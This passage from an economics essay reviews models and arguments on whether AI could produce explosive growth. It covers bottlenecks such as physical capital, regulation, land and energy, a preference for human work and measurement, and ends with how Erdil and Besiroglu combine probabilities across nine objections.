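| 0.75 | −0.33 | 3.4 times | 4.7 times |

Even the largest of these rises would average 30% growth a year only if it happened within six years. The table holds other capital fixed, so it leaves out factories and machines that AI helps to build. But it suggests that AI workers without robots could produce a large boom that is still much smaller than the growth model predicts.

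Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, allowing automation to speed up research, which leads to more automation. They base the simulation on US history since 1950. To measure how much work machines had taken over, they had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each task was in different years. They call this their "heroic measurement". By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

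If AI continues the pattern of US business as a whole, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

The dates in the faster case are hard to take literally because it starts with 4.2% growth in 2020, about twice the normal rate. In the slower case, the long-run growth rate is very sensitive to a measure of how strongly growth feeds on itself. The measure is 0.95 in the simulation, which gives a long-run rate of 19% a year, though the economy would take far longer than 50 years to approach it. At 0.90 the rate would be 9%, and above 1 growth would accelerate without limit.

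The bigger disagreement with Erdil and Besiroglu is about when AI will be able to do the last tasks that only humans can do now. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model too. Jones and Tonetti expect this to take decades because they assume automation will spread gradually from task to task, as it has before. The chip calculation instead assumes software that can already do a whole job.

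Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes Jones's gradual timing and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) finds that Jones has strong reasons for expecting slow growth. Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, so his forecast doesn't depend on AI progress stalling.

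### Unlimited intelligence with limited equipment

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) divide the economy into intelligence and physical work. Intelligence work is anything people can do remotely. Physical work includes surgery and classroom teaching, which take a lot of thought but have to happen in person. AI can improve a lesson plan, for example, but pupils still need a teacher and a classroom, so beyond some point better plans hardly help.

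Kording and Marinescu set the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work at 0.6, which corresponds to ρ = −0.67. With that value, if physical output stays fixed, total output approaches a ceiling no matter how much AI the economy adds. They call this intelligence saturation.

The paper reports wages and levels of output but doesn't give a growth rate for the economy. Its equations and baseline values are enough to work one out. Once AI does all the intelligence work, adding unlimited AI raises output another 3.2 times. If the amount of AI doubles every six months, output grows by about 75% in the first year but only 3% in the fifth. So even an economy with a firm ceiling could grow explosively for a year or two. (Several of the baseline values are illustrative, so this is an example and not a forecast.)

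The ceiling depends on physical output staying fixed. Kording and Marinescu defend this assumption by noting that US capital grew only 3.4% a year from 1987 to 2024, while the price of computing halves about every two years. They add that the price of an industrial robot took 30 years to fall from over $100,000 to about $20,000. But human workers built that capital. If AI could run factories and robots could build more of them, as Binder expects, physical output would grow too and the ceiling would keep rising.

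The direct evidence cited about AI is weak for this purpose. Studies found that chatbots saved workers about 3% to 5% of their time, but those chatbots couldn't do anyone's whole job. The elasticity of 0.6 comes from studies of capital and labour in manufacturing, because nobody has measured it for physical and intelligence work.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, call saturation a limiting case and the underlying elasticity "highly uncertain". They estimate growth from what companies are spending. Five large US technology firms invested $381 billion in 2025 and forecast about $755 billion for 2026. Wachter and Wachter calculate that this increase is justified only if the firms expect AI to become about 2.7 times as productive. Depending on whether similar jumps follow, AI would add 5 to 58 percentage points to total US growth by 2030,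 or roughly 1% to 12% a year over four years. The estimate depends on the firms' judgement, and companies have overinvested in new technologies before.

### Besiroglu's reply

Besiroglu reasonably criticized bottleneck arguments for not including an estimate of how fast the economy would grow. In their paper, he and Erdil make the same criticism of objections based on physical limits and scarce resources.

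Jones and Tonetti give growth rates, dates and the assumptions behind them, so anyone who disagrees can change the elasticity or the speed of automation and see how the results change. Wachter and Wachter also give growth rates. Kording and Marinescu explain why growth would stop but leave readers to calculate how fast the economy would grow until then.

The same demand applies to Erdil and Besiroglu's own formula, which gives the size of the rise but not how long it would take. A forecaster who uses it therefore needs a separate estimate of how quickly AI would take over tasks. In the growth model, an economy that saves 20% and pays $46,000 per AI worker takes about ten years to grow eightfold, if nothing wears out. If output could rise at most eightfold, growth would slow well before then.

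### Regulation

Governments could limit how much computing power developers use for training, ban AI from working unsupervised in courts and hospitals, or use copyright law to keep training data from developers. Erdil and Besiroglu think it "unlikely" that regulation would prevent explosive growth, which on their scale means a probability of 10% to 33%.

They argue that AI would be too valuable to hold back for decades, especially if countries feared falling behind rivals. They compare it to nuclear weapons, which spread despite arms control, rather than nuclear power, which regulation has restricted more effectively. Erdil told Patel that people's intuitions come from housing, nuclear power and supersonic flight, where looser rules would be useful but wouldn't double the economy.

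Their historical example is Britain, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports from the 1780s to the 1840s. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the laws. This is good evidence that a country can't keep a valuable technology to itself, but weaker evidence about whether governments can restrict its use at home, because hospitals and courts can't easily hide what they do.

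Erdil expects some countries to regulate less and grow faster. That would weaken the effect of regulation but also delay explosive growth in world output. If countries with a tenth of the world's output grew by 30% a year and the rest by 3%, the world would grow by less than 6%.

### Land and energy

More workers and machines don't create more land or sunlight. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that some resource must eventually limit growth, but they think it "unlikely" (a 10% to 33% chance) that this would happen soon enough to prevent explosive growth.

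Like Shulman, they find room for energy use to grow about a thousandfold. Buildings and roads cover only 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow at least a hundredfold, even if each unit of output used as much land and energy as it does now. They say this leaves room for explosive growth if full automation takes 20 years or less. The limit is closer to 17 years, since a hundredfold rise over 20 years averages only 26% a year.

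They also make a rough estimate from history. Growth has become about 30 times faster since the first farming societies, and in that time it met one new bottleneck, slow population growth. Treating such bottlenecks as random events gives a 40% chance of meeting another before growth speeds up tenfold. They settled on a lower probability, partly because scarce resources could stop growth from accelerating only if they held output back much more than existing evidence suggests. They also think the switch from human to AI workers could still cause explosive growth for a time, even if the objection is right.

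The global totals may be too reassuring. Most empty land is far from ports, cities and power lines, and people who live nearby may object to building on it. The small share of income that natural resources earn today could also rise quickly if they became scarce while everything else became abundant. This would be another case of the Baumol effect, with land rather than human work as the scarce input.

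### Work that people want people to do

Computers play better chess than any human, yet people still pay to watch human champions. Customers might also prefer human teachers, therapists and waiters, however good the AI alternatives were. Restrepo's model also allows some work to stay with people.

Erdil and Besiroglu apply the task formula here too, with f as the share of tasks that customers want people to do. They guess that f is 5% to 10% and ρ is about −0.4, which would allow output to grow thousands of times larger. They think it "very unlikely" (1% to 10%) that a preference for human work would prevent explosive growth. They add that AI systems might one day own property and spend money, and then human tastes would no longer set all prices. Military power, energy use and chip production could grow explosively in any case.

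The low probability seems reasonable if their guess about f is right, but they give little evidence for that guess. People's tastes may also change as they get richer. Someone who already has every manufactured good they want might spend most of any extra income on human attention.

### Whether more of the same counts as growth

If the world's population doubled and everyone lived as they do now, output would double too. But AI workers don't buy food or houses for themselves. For output to double, people would have to consume or invest twice as much each, and they may not want twice as much of what they already have.

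Erdil and Besiroglu see "some kernel of truth" in this objection. They reply that raising everyone to the living standards of their country's richest residents would multiply output many times without any new technology, but they concede that explosive growth would be much harder if AI couldn't speed up invention. They don't estimate a separate probability for this objection.

Trammell describes an economy that produces only horses, which people ride, milk and use for leather. Ten horses are better than five, but no number of horses would give their owner a modern American's standard of living. Besiroglu similarly told Patel that the Industrial Revolution brought new kinds of transport, food and medicine rather than huge numbers of pre-industrial houses.

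New goods also make growth harder to measure. Statisticians calculate growth by weighting each good by its share of spending. Trammell says this share often starts small, rises as the good gets cheaper, and falls once people have all they want. If AI made older goods almost free, most spending would go to newer goods that were still hard to produce, so those would count most in the growth figures. Measured growth could then stay modest for a time even if AI did all the work and daily life was changing quickly.

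Erdil and Besiroglu consider it "unlikely" (10% to 33%) that official statistics would miss explosive growth. They cite a study that found that counting free online content would have added only about 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth from 1995 to 2014. That finding is weak evidence about whether statistics would miss growth from goods that don't exist yet.

### Combining the probabilities

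Erdil and Besiroglu assess nine objections in all:

| Chance that each prevents explosive growth | Objections |
|---|---|
| 10% to 33% | Regulation; land, energy and other fixed inputs; slow automation; AI that people can't trust to do what they want; growth that statistics miss |
| 1% to 10% | Unexpectedly difficult research; preference for human work; the record of earlier technologies; physical limits |

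None of these is likely to prevent explosive growth alone, but together they easily could. If they were independent, the chance of avoiding all nine would be between 9% and 57%.

Erdil and Besiroglu's overall estimate is higher, at 33% to 66%, because they expect the objections to be correlated. For example, several depend on ρ. If tasks substitute for each other easily, regulation, unreliable AI and a preference for human service all matter less. If the nine objections overlapped completely, the chance of explosive growth would be 67% to 90%.

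If AI can do most or all of the economy's tasks, they consider any probability below 20% unreasonably low. Trammell thinks growth ten times faster than today's is more likely than not within 50 years, even allowing for the chance that AI and robots never become that capable.
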